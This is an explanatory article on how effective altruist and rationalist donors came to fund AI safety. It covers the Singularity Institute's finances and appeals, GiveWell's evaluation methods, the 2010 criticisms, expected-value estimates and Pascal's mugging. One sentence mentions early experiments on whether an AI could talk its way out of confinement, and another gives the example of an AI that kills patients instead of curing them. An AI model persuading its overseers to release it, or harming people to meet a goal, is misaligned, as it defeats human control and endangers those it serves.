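# Should charity money go to AI safety? How effective altruist and rationalist donors took up the cause, and the disputes that followed

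## What is the dispute about, and who takes part in it?

Donors use the term "AI safety" to mean work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. A small American charity, the Singularity Institute, began asking for money to make future AI safe around 2000. The cause spread through two overlapping communities. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with money and time. The rationalist community is the group of readers and writers around the website LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute. People in both communities have long argued over whether AI safety deserves money that could otherwise go to people dying now of diseases that are cheap to prevent.

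A donor with $1,000 could give it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates in *Our Top Charities* that each net costs about $6 to provide, so the gift would buy about 165. GiveWell also estimates that the nets save one life for roughly every $5,500, so $1,000 saves a little under a fifth of a life on average. The donor could instead give the money to an institute that studies how to keep future AI systems from doing harm. That would pay for some days of a researcher's time, but nobody can say how many lives those days would save. They may well save none, but if the danger is real and the work reduces it even slightly, they may save more than any number of nets could.

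### The terms

"Friendly AI", the oldest of the terms, was the Singularity Institute's name for a very powerful AI whose goals fit what humans want. The introductory article *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defined it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity, and gave the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of the opposite. An AI told to end a disease would be Friendly if it looked for a cure, but not if it killed the patients. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated this as an engineering problem and set out the design features and cognitive architecture that a benevolent mind would need. The institute at first asked donors to pay for building a particular machine. Until 2006, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, its tax form gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". AI safety is a wider term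 that includes studying, testing and regulating machines that other people build. For example, a donor supports AI safety by funding a doctoral student who studies how to check whether a system pursues the goal its makers gave it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the terms for describing the size of the danger. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom gives a world war fought with conventional weapons as an example that falls outside the definition, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

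Donors can compare work on such a danger with buying bed nets by using expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. A $1,000 gift with a 1% chance of saving fifty lives has an expected value of half a life saved, which is more than the same money is expected to save if spent on nets, although the gift has a 99% chance of achieving nothing. The results become much stranger when the calculation includes everyone who might ever be born, as it does under longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

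Before comparing charities, effective altruists usually compare whole problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the size of the problem. Malaria, for example, kills around 600,000 people a year. Neglectedness is how little others already spend on it. A private gift does less for a disease that governments pay to treat than for one that nobody treats. Tractability is how far money can help. Donors can buy nets that protect people from malaria, but they can't buy anything that prevents an earthquake. By these tests, AI safety was an odd candidate in 2000. It was plainly neglected, since hardly any scientists worked on it, but its importance depended on whether one believed a forecast. Tractability was a problem because nobody could name anything to buy that would help as nets do against malaria.

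### How GiveWell judged charities

GiveWell grew out of an informal group of people in finance who wanted to know where to give and found that good data often did not exist. Two of them, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs in 2007 to do the research full time. Charity evaluators at the time tended to look at overheads and executive pay, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman told the news agency AFP in an explainer that the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard carried in October 2026. GiveWell asked how much good a charity did. Its blog post *Updated thoughts on our key criteria*, from about 2012, names three things its staff had looked for over the years: evidence that a programme works, cost-effectiveness, and room for more funding. GiveWell's *Our Criteria* (2012) lists a fourth requirement, willingness to share detailed information.

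GiveWell's staff first asked charities for evidence that their programmes worked, but very few could provide it, because good studies are expensive and hard to run. By 2012 the staff were instead looking first for programmes with strong independent research behind them, and then for charities that carried those programmes out. Nets are the model case, and GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that using one cuts malaria deaths by about 40 to 55%, depending on the place. Even for nets, the staff list open questions, including how many of the nets people use and how long the protection lasts.

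The cost per life comes from a model based on such studies. GiveWell (2021), in a guide since updated, distinguishes countable outputs, such as nets delivered, from outcomes, such as lives saved. At $6 per net and $5,500 per life saved, it takes more than 900 nets to save one life, since most people who sleep under a net would not have died of malaria without it. GiveWell rounds the cost per life up to the nearest $500 because its models cannot distinguish between programmes that differ by a few hundred dollars. The models also include value judgements, such as how much extra income for a poor family is worth as much as preventing a death. In a September 2026 account of its methods, GiveWell called its figures "extremely rough" and warned against taking them literally. The malaria side of the dispute, like the AI side, therefore relies partly on estimates. Researchers have measured how nets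 affect death rates, but the cost per life is an estimate that draws on those measurements.

Room for more funding is the question of what the next dollar will do, as opposed to the average dollar. GiveWell gives an invented example from Nigeria. The first $1 million for mosquito nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A further $2 million goes to areas with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life. GiveWell also moves hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If a donor fills a gap that GiveWell would have filled anyway, GiveWell's money goes elsewhere, and the gift in effect pays for another charity's programme.

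The same reasoning applies to very large grants. GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* describes a $276 million grant for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2027 to 2029. GiveWell thinks half of those nets would have reached people without it.

This method is of little use for evaluating an organisation that does AI safety research. Donors can count the organisation's papers, workshops and trained researchers, but its intended outcome is that a catastrophe does not happen. Researchers can compare villages that received nets with villages that did not, but nobody can compare a world in which the institute did its work with one in which it did not. Without some such comparison, the cost per life depends on a probability that somebody has to estimate by judgement. It is also hard to estimate what the next dollar will do without knowing what earlier dollars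 did.

This was not unique to AI safety. GiveWell found it impractical in most fields outside global health and nutrition to connect what can be measured with what matters. An education charity, for example, might show higher test scores without showing that they lead to better lives. GiveWell's *Our Criteria for Top Charities* (2020) acknowledges that its staff can thoroughly understand the impact of only a relatively small part of the sector. Failing to qualify as a top charity is therefore weak evidence that a charity is useless.

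GiveWell's founders recognised that the method excluded some kinds of projects. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) introduced a second arm of research that could consider any kind of project in any field. It took about a quarter of the staff's research time, and donors had committed at least $1 million in advance to the projects it chose. A month later, *GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) listed what the new arm would look for. The first item was "upside", the chance that a project goes extremely well, which Karnofsky said was limited for delivering nets by established methods. He accepted that projects might fail but wanted to be able to recognise failure, so he strongly preferred projects with specific deliverables. He declined to rank projects simply by the expected good they would do. The looser rules thus removed some of the obstacles to funding AI safety but left others, and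 in 2012 GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute. The new arm later became Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of AI safety.

### The two communities

Effective altruism took much of its moral argument from the philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he argued that anyone who would ruin good clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond should also give up luxuries to save children far away. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, applied this argument to his own income. According to EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, he calculated that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that by living modestly on a professor's salary he could pay for some 42,000 cures in his lifetime. In November 2009 he launched Giving What We Can with William MacAskill and Bernadette Young. Its members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. In the first year 64 people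 joined, and their pledges came to $21 million.

MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly launched 80,000 Hours in February 2011 to advise people on careers that do good. Later that year the two Oxford projects needed a legal parent organization with paid staff, and seventeen members chose the name "Centre for Effective Altruism" in a vote. The founders had not intended the centre to be very visible to the public, but "effective altruism" became the name of the whole movement, including GiveWell, which was already four years old.

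Concern about AI was part of the rationalist community from its beginning, whereas GiveWell and Giving What We Can began with poverty and disease. The Singularity Institute was already six years old when the economist Robin Hanson started a blog called *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's posts there on how people reason badly and how they might reason better.

The two groups had close ties from the start. Ord, MacAskill, Carl Shulman and Sam Bankman-Fried had all been active on Felificia, an online forum for utilitarians. Shulman also took part in one of Yudkowsky's early experiments on whether an AI could talk its way out of confinement, and Bankman-Fried later headed the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2013 the first Effective Altruism Summit brought together staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute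 (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Singer and Karnofsky gave keynote speeches, as did Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, technology investors who were funding AI safety. In the movement's first survey, a year later, 813 people said they considered themselves members. Among the charities they gave to, three recommended by GiveWell ranked highest and MIRI came fourth.

The groups overlap, but their members don't all agree. Richard Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami who supports effective altruism, told AFP that the movement's three big causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, and he called the last "the most controversial one". Many people who give to malaria charities on GiveWell's advice have never taken an interest in AI. Outsiders also take part, including scholars who study philanthropy or AI and, more recently, politicians. According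 to The Standard, many in the Trump administration regard effective altruism as a source of exaggerated fears about AI.

### What it means to live on donations

Customers can leave a company that makes a bad product, and voters can remove a government that spends badly, but the people this kind of charity is meant to help can do neither. Families in Congo do not pay for their nets or vote on whether they arrive. AI safety work is supposed to protect everyone alive and a great many people not yet born, but few people know that it exists. These charities survive by persuading donors, who never use what they pay for.

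AI safety has never had a donor base as broad as GiveWell's. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* counts more than 35,000 donors and $616 million raised, with 84% of the money from individuals and family foundations. To avoid depending on any one donor, GiveWell lets none of them cover more than a fifth of its operating costs in a year. *Timeline of AI safety* names Thiel and Tallinn as the key funders of AI safety up to 2012, and Open Philanthropy and Elon Musk as the key funders of the following decade. With so few donors, one person's change of mind can start an organisation or close it. The advantage is that a single convinced donor can back an idea that thousands of cautious ones would pass over. Essays, private conversations and published reviews have also carried unusual weight, because there are few donors to persuade and a charity with no measured results has little else to show them.

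The two sides of the dispute also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, makes grants mostly with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been the largest donor to the programmes that GiveWell recommends and a leading funder of AI safety. It has promised to set aside $175 million in 2026 for GiveWell's recommendations. Each year, its staff must decide how to divide one budget between causes such as bed nets and AI safety research.

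### Timeline

Most of these dates come from *Timeline of AI safety*, EA Forum and The Standard.

- **2000:** Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute.
- **2007:** Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld start GiveWell.
- **2009:** Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launch Giving What We Can.
- **2011:** 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism begin work; GiveWell opens GiveWell Labs and forms a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.
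- **2012:** GiveWell declines to recommend the Singularity Institute, which becomes MIRI the next year.
- **2014:** Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; GiveWell and Good Ventures name their partnership the Open Philanthropy Project.
- **2016:** Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell and grants $30 million to OpenAI.
- **2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff start the AI company Anthropic.
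- **2022:** FTX collapses in November, and its charitable fund with it; OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **2025:** Open Philanthropy changes its name to Coefficient Giving in November.
- **2026:** In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning about AI companies, and days later Dario Amodei publishes an essay in favour of a slowdown.

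## Who first paid for friendly AI, and what were donors told?

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and the Atkinses provided its first money. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki, dates the first donations from the public to April 2001, when the institute gained tax-exempt status.

The founders at first hoped to speed up the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to realise that such a machine would not necessarily follow human morality, so building one quickly could end in disaster and making it safe was the urgent task. Donors could follow the gradual change in the institute's mission statements. In 2007 the staff replaced the original purpose, creating a Friendly AI, with "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", an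 AI that can handle every kind of intellectual task. The 2010 version added a research community and a much wider aim, to "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances".

*Timeline of AI safety* sums this up as a move from creating friendly AI to reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. But the institute never quite gave up the first aim. In a February 2011 interview for GiveWell, its staff told Karnofsky that they were still preparing for a project to build a Friendly AI. They thought the project could one day cost several million dollars a year.

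In the early years, donors had little to look at besides Yudkowsky's papers. The institute started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in 2001 but cancelled it in 2003 because Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem to solve. That April he told a mailing list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he planned to write a book on rationality to attract talent.

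### Thiel, the Summit and LessWrong

Tyler Emerson became executive director in 2004, and in February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That December, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. Donors had given enough to receive the full match by February 2006, when Thiel also joined the board of advisers.

In May 2006 the institute held its first Singularity Summit, a one-day conference at Stanford University, in cooperation with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The "singularity" is the supposed point at which machines overtake human intelligence and begin to transform the world. The Summit became an annual event, with talks by scientists, investors and futurists. Entry was free until 2008, when the institute began charging fees and seeking sponsors, and in 2010 the conference made a small profit. The Summit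 gave the institute publicity at almost no cost, but its well-known speakers did not necessarily endorse the work on Friendly AI.

The institute found many of its later supporters through Yudkowsky's writing. In February 2009 he opened LessWrong, a community site where many future visiting fellows first heard of the institute. The fellows, mostly students, worked with the staff for a few months in return for room and board. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself" in donations. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that put his ideas about reasoning into J. K. Rowling's world. At least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through the novel.

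### The accounts

In 2011 Brandon Reinhart, a LessWrong reader who had never given to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), copied the figures from its 2002 to 2009 tax filings into a spreadsheet and published the results as *SIAI—An Examination*. Contrary to his expectations, the institute did not lose money or live on small gifts from futurism enthusiasts.

The institute ended 2004 with about $32,450. Its income rose sharply from 2006, when large donors arrived. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's public support. The institute took in more than it spent in every year except 2008, when it used part of the 2007 surplus. Even so, its reserves at the time of Reinhart's analysis would not have covered a year's costs. Reinhart thought the number of donors was growing but did not expect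 the institute to stop depending on large donors soon.

Much of the money went to salaries. From 2002 to 2005 Yudkowsky received research grants instead of a salary. According to the filings, public donations did not fund these grants because he was an officer of the charity. He drew a salary from 2006. A LessWrong commenter found in the 2008 filing that Yudkowsky earned $88,610 that year, Emerson about $60,000 and a third employee about $37,000. Reinhart considered Yudkowsky's pay reasonable because a software developer in private industry could earn a fair amount more. He also noted that total pay for officers had fallen since 2006 while donations rose.

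Reinhart concluded that no money was missing, although one of the bookkeeping errors he found looked alarming. The 2006 filing opened with $70,179 less than the institute should have had at the end of 2005. He traced the gap to programme costs of about $72,000 that someone had apparently left out of part of the 2005 form.

The institute reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of its gross receipts of $631,794 for that year. Amy Willey, an intern who had arrived in September, discovered in November that a former contractor had embezzled the money. The institute pressed criminal charges and eventually recovered some of the money. Willey became chief compliance officer by the end of the year and later chief operating officer. According to a comment under Reinhart's analysis, board members gained online access to the bank accounts and began reviewing transactions every month. The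 commenter also said that the board had largely changed and now consisted of Yudkowsky, the institute's president Michael Vassar, and three major recent donors.

Some readers took the theft as evidence about the institute's competence. One called it "totally embarrassing" that people who meant to protect humanity had not guarded against such an ordinary risk. Another argued that anyone who could steal money from the institute might also steal dangerous code. A third replied that the AI research was separate from the rest of the institute, and that people accused Yudkowsky of being too secretive about it far more often than of being too careless.

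The interview with Karnofsky gives rough figures for the period after Reinhart's filings end. By February 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year. It paid Yudkowsky about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000, and the fellows programme cost about $15,000 a month. Over the previous year it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total, and the institute could not have covered its costs without his gift.

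These sums were small for a charity that hoped to affect the whole future of humanity. By 2024, the same organisation was spending $6.51 million a year, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. But $500,000 spent on bed nets would save about ninety people, at GiveWell's current estimate of the cost per life saved.

Reinhart decided to donate, and MIRI's *Top Contributors* now lists a total of $50,050 from him. The filings had convinced him that the institute handled its money carefully, but he couldn't judge from them whether its research was any good. He asked how donors could verify the value of that research in the coming years, and urged the staff to publish more about what they were working on.

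### The criticism of 2010

Readers of LessWrong had begun asking for such evidence the summer before. Alexander Kruel, who posted as XiXiDu, asked why he should believe the institute's claims. He had no way to judge how likely a rapidly improving superhuman AI was, and if the institute gave him a probability, he would still have to decide whether to trust the data behind it. The arguments seemed to him a complicated set of estimates that supported one another, with little that an outsider could check.

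The sharpest criticism came from Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics who wrote as "multifoliaterose". He shared the institute's concern about existential risk and considered reducing it ultimately more important than aid to poor countries. But in August 2010 he argued in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* that donating to the institute probably increased that risk.

Sinick argued that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and of whatever cause the speaker promotes. His example was Yudkowsky's remark that if a meteorite killed him, Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and a colleague would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one appeared. Sinick thought listeners would take this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work mattered more than almost anyone else's. Most of the clever people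 Sinick knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and Sinick believed they were now less willing to think about existential risk than if they had never heard of him. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute that they would give once it required its staff to avoid such claims.

Later that month he argued that charities have weak incentives to do well, because the people they serve can't easily report back to donors and staff can fool themselves about their own work. Donors should assume the worst, he said, about a charity that doesn't open itself to scrutiny. He suggested they put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account for money to be given to charity later, until a more transparent organisation working on existential risk appeared. He also urged the institute to publish a page listing its mistakes, as GiveWell did.

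Carl Shulman, who worked with the institute, accepted that it had put some people off the subject but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar replied, as Sinick understood their correspondence, that people who could be put off by such remarks were too irrational to be of much use. Sinick found this unconvincing and invited Vassar to correct him in public. Another commenter said that so much seemed to depend on one man because too few people had thought seriously about the problem for a research field to exist yet. He expected that to be visibly less true in another ten years.

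Other replies appealed to the size of the stakes. One commenter argued that even a very secretive and ineffective institute could be worth more than a proven health charity if the alternative was extinction. In the comments on GiveWell's blog (2010), Paul Crowley told Sinick that donors didn't need to be confident that their gift would reduce the risk, only to expect a non-negligible reduction. Sinick agreed, but thought that in practice donors had to be especially careful to check that an organisation was doing any good at all. This was a reasonable answer, because he had first complained that the institute might be doing harm, and larger stakes also make harm matter more.

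Sinick had little evidence on that point beyond the reactions of people he had met. Several readers wrote that they had felt the same unease, and one thought he had understated the problem. But nobody had counted how many people Yudkowsky drove away with his style, and his style had also attracted many of the institute's supporters.

By October Sinick regretted his approach. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* he wrote that his concerns were sincere but that his series of posts had been, in a sense, a failure. He had told the institute to consider how it sounded to others but had not done so himself. In February 2014 he added a note to the original post, saying he had since learned that his picture of the institute was somewhat unrepresentative, and that the institute had changed so much since 2010 that his criticisms no longer applied. He still thought they had been legitimate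 at the time, but less important than he had believed.

### Matching campaigns and "optimal philanthropy"

In December 2010, four months after Sinick's first post, the institute asked the public for money again. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Edwin Evans, the head of a small software company, promised to match every gift made by January 20, 2011, up to a total of $125,000. If the public gave the full amount, the institute would receive $250,000, enough to cover its costs for half a year.

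Michael Anissimov of the institute wrote the appeal, *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. After announcing the match, he asked whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy", which he defined as getting the greatest expected future benefit to humanity from each dollar. GiveWell's readers were asking a similar question, but Anissimov gave a different kind of answer. He argued that intelligent machines might design still more intelligent ones and transform the world for better or worse, so donors had an extraordinary chance to influence the outcome. Tallinn added that humanity had "only one shot at getting the transition right". The appeal listed talks, the first draft of a book on rationality and the Summit as achievements, but it did not estimate how much any of them reduced the danger. Some supporters made their own estimates in lives saved per dollar.

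LessWrong readers responded with gifts, many of them small and some hard to afford. A user called Rain gave $2,700, the whole balance of a bank account, and later another $850. Other readers argued at length about whether this was sensible, and Rain explained that there were other savings. A student gave $100, and a donor in India found that $500 "really pinches" in rupees. Someone else wrote a cheque for $13,200. Early in the campaign, when the total stood at $8,500, one donor estimated that about $6,700 of it came from people who had announced their gifts in a single discussion.

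A match doubles a gift only if the backers would otherwise have kept their money. Tallinn and Evans were already donors, and the appeal did not explain what they would do with any money left unmatched. It is also unclear how urgently the institute needed the money. A few weeks after the campaign closed, Karnofsky asked whether the institute could do more with substantially more funding. The staff replied that they had no immediate plans for the extra money, but wanted a slight surplus so that they could hire good people or take up opportunities as they arose.

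The second campaign ran until August 31, 2011, again with $125,000 in matching money. This time the institute named nineteen backers, including Zahra, Cartmell, Evans, a staff member and a LessWrong user who posted as an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The institute was clearly trying to reach beyond its few large donors, and said it would also apply for grants and advertise a fundraising credit card. But Thiel was still its best-known supporter. *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011) quoted him explaining his gifts as an investor would, by asking where "a small amount" could "make a big difference".

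The appeal also reported a "wildly successful" training camp in rationality. One reader replied that the only evidence was the institute's own word and a few participants' self-reports, and asked how anyone would know if the camp had failed. Another complained that the staff were creating a false sense of urgency, since a similar campaign had run only months earlier, but donated anyway. Rain again donated an entire bank balance, this time $5,100.

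Some of the institute's plans for the following year addressed criticisms made in 2010. It promised to put its planning and policy documents on its website and to publish a list of open research problems so that outsiders could see what its work involved. It also planned to publish "well-researched documents" arguing that reducing existential risk was optimal philanthropy, a claim it had been using to raise money since the previous December.

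## Can a small chance of preventing extinction outweigh a proven charity?

When the Singularity Institute told donors that reducing existential risk was the best use of their money, it relied on an argument about the size of the future. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars, and supposed that each could support ten billion people. On those assumptions, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling these stars. If people could also live as simulated minds in computers, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

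Despite the cost of delay, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants the greatest total of worthwhile lives should put safety ahead of speed in developing technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades wastes almost nothing compared with extinction. He calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the cost of delay, but people now usually use it to mean the cost of extinction.

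Ten years later Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the same case without leaving the Earth:

1. The planet will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and at least a billion people can live on it at a time. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives.
2. Suppose that somebody lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, for example from 10% to 9.999999%. Written as a fraction, the change is 10⁻⁸.
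3. Multiplying the two gives 10⁸, so this barely visible change saves 100 million lives in expectation.

Saving that many people with bed nets would cost about $550 billion at GiveWell's current estimate. Bostrom then repeated the calculation with 10⁵² simulated lives, which he gave only a 1% chance of being possible. He wrote that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth 10²⁰ lives. His inputs actually give 10³⁰, which is ten billion times as many. Critics dislike the argument partly because an error that large makes no difference to its conclusion.

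The argument also needs moral assumptions. Bostrom assumed that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. He quoted the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys all later history.

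Many donors care only about people who are alive now or will exist anyway, so they don't count it as a loss if someone never comes to exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would take an average of about forty years from each of six billion people. He considered this comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, and called it "a very important but not completely dominating concern". He thought the stakes might be higher if some people now alive had even a 1% chance of living long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy. But these donors would then also want technology to arrive before they died of old age.

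### Eight lives per dollar

Bostrom's examples did not include a price, but Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave one in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit. She estimated that $100 of funding, or half a day of somebody's time, would save "something like 800 lives". The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the conference live, reported that she ended by calling for money for AI research and for the institute, and that she put the risk from AI at 7% and the number of lives affected at about seven billion. Together the two figures imply about 490 million expected deaths.

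That year, GiveWell had estimated that VillageReach, a charity that helps deliver vaccines, would save lives for under $1,000 each. At $1,000 a life, $100 saves a tenth of a life, so Salamon's figure was about 8,000 times higher, even though she had counted only people already alive.

Her estimate requires that the danger is close to 7%, that research done in advance can remove much of it, and that new money quickly produces the right research. It also requires that the research does no harm, which Sinick doubted the following year. The rate of eight lives saved per dollar is itself suspicious. The expected death toll is 490 million, so if every dollar saved eight lives, about $60 million would remove the whole danger.

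One LessWrong commenter restated Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar as a probability. Each dollar would have roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, so doubling the institute's budget for a year would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance. The claim sounds far more modest in this form, and the commenter did not find it obviously crazy.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* gives a similar estimate and shows every step. It assumes a 10% risk from AI, that a hundred good papers at $100,000 each would persuade the 30% of researchers who don't yet take safety seriously but could be convinced, and that the risk falls in proportion to the number persuaded. Each dollar then lowers the risk by three in a billion. The essay converts this to a little over two lives per dollar and calls the result so enormous that its author is "instantly suspicious of the model".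 But three in a billion multiplied by seven billion people is twenty-one lives. The author distrusted the result and still missed an error of a factor of ten, which suggests that common sense is little help in checking numbers of this kind.

In 2013 Alexander Kruel, who had questioned the institute's claims in 2010, published the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" and attributed it to Salamon. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, objected that Kruel had left out her warning, "Don't trust this calculation too much." Another of Salamon's defenders said she had been estimating the value of a good outcome from AI in general, not of a gift to one institute. A defender of Kruel replied that the figure was not a casual remark, because it had been on her slide.

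Kruel did misquote Salamon, since the sentence was his own and she had not tied the rate to the institute. But she had given a rate per $100 and ended the talk by asking for money for the institute. Muehlhauser himself quoted her telling the audience that "the bargain seems robust", and said he definitely disagreed. Salamon then agreed with him, saying the question seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009 and she would no longer call any particular calculation robust. Her estimate had fallen, she said, but was still high.

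### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for a puzzle about expected value. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people. The victim is almost certain this is a lie. But if the victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that it's true, the stranger can threaten a quadrillion people, making the expected harm a thousand lives. The stranger can offset any smaller probability by threatening more people. Multiplying probabilities by outcomes therefore seems to oblige the victim to pay, which almost nobody thinks is right.

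Many people had made a similar argument to Karnofsky about charity, telling him that groups working against extinction must be the best to support because "any imaginable probability of success" would give them the highest expected value. Some of the institute's supporters had come close to saying this in 2010.

The institute's leaders rejected the argument. Yudkowsky had named the mugging as an example of a fallacy, and he said people working on existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities. He thought some of the available work had at least a medium chance of making a difference, so nobody needed to fund long shots. He also argued that people who say any probability is enough no longer have to care what the evidence is. Vassar told Karnofsky that he was attacking a straw man, and Karnofsky accepted that important members of the institute's staff shared his dislike of such arguments.

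In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews raised the charge again, objecting that nobody can tell whether a charity cuts the risk of doom by 10⁻¹⁷ or by a far smaller number, although the calculation depends on the difference. Scott Alexander replied that year in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on Slate Star Codex, that the AI risk movement agrees the argument from tiny probabilities is philosophically shaky and "neither depends on it nor uses it very often".

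Part of the confusion is over whether the small chance of success is that of one donation or of the whole field. Even at Salamon's rate, a $100 gift has only about a one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. One vote is also very unlikely to decide a large election, but nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging, because all the votes together certainly decide the result. So the question is whether all the work on AI safety together has a decent chance of mattering. A LessWrong commenter guessed that even unlimited money for research would reduce existential risk by only about 1%, and didn't trust even that figure because they thought people were so bad at judging small probabilities. Another replied that the first commenter could hardly be 97% sure that humanity had so little control over its future.

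### Karnofsky's correction

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky gave a mathematical reason for distrusting large estimates. Most people, he wrote, would choose a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging five. The website BeerAdvocate builds this instinct into its rankings by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. A new beer with one five-star review therefore scores only 3.78, while one with a hundred scores 4.88.

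The ten imaginary reviews act as a "prior", a belief held before seeing the evidence. Karnofsky wanted donors to treat charities the same way. He asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, to work out the mathematics.

Suppose that the value of possible donations follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone estimates that one donation is worth X, and the error in that estimate has a variance of s². The best guess is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, with each weighted by one divided by its variance:

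(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²)

Two charities might each have an estimated value of 10. If s is 1 for the first, so that its estimate is about as reliable as the prior, its corrected value is 10/2, or 5. If the second has a rougher estimate, with an s of 10, its corrected value is 10/101, or about 0.1, which is about a fiftieth of the first charity's.

Suppose the estimate is so rough that the truth could easily be zero or twice the claim. Karnofsky represented this by setting s equal to X, which turns the formula into X/(1 + X²), or just under 1/X for large claims. A threat to harm one person then gets a weight of a half, and a threat to harm a hundred gets about a hundredth, so the mugger loses by exaggerating. A donor who only assumes a 99.99% chance that the mugger's claim is worthless lacks this protection, because the mugger can multiply the claim by another million.

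In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky extended the correction to choices between charities. If the error in an estimate grows in proportion to the estimate, the corrected value at first rises with the estimate and then falls. In that case, a donor who always chooses the highest estimate will tend to choose the charity with the worst evidence.

Several readers pointed out that Karnofsky had rejected only a careless way of estimating expected value, not expected value itself. Amodei thought this missed the larger point. As he understood Karnofsky, maximising expected value might be the right goal in theory, but explicit calculations usually mislead people because they are too hard to get right, and intuition and rules of thumb are more reliable.

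### How strange can a charity be?

Karnofsky's result depends heavily on the bell curve, whose very thin tails make extreme values almost impossible. In his example, a donation worth 10 lies ten standard deviations from the mean. The curve is about 5 × 10²¹ times lower there than at its centre, so the prior almost rules out such a charity before anyone looks at the evidence.

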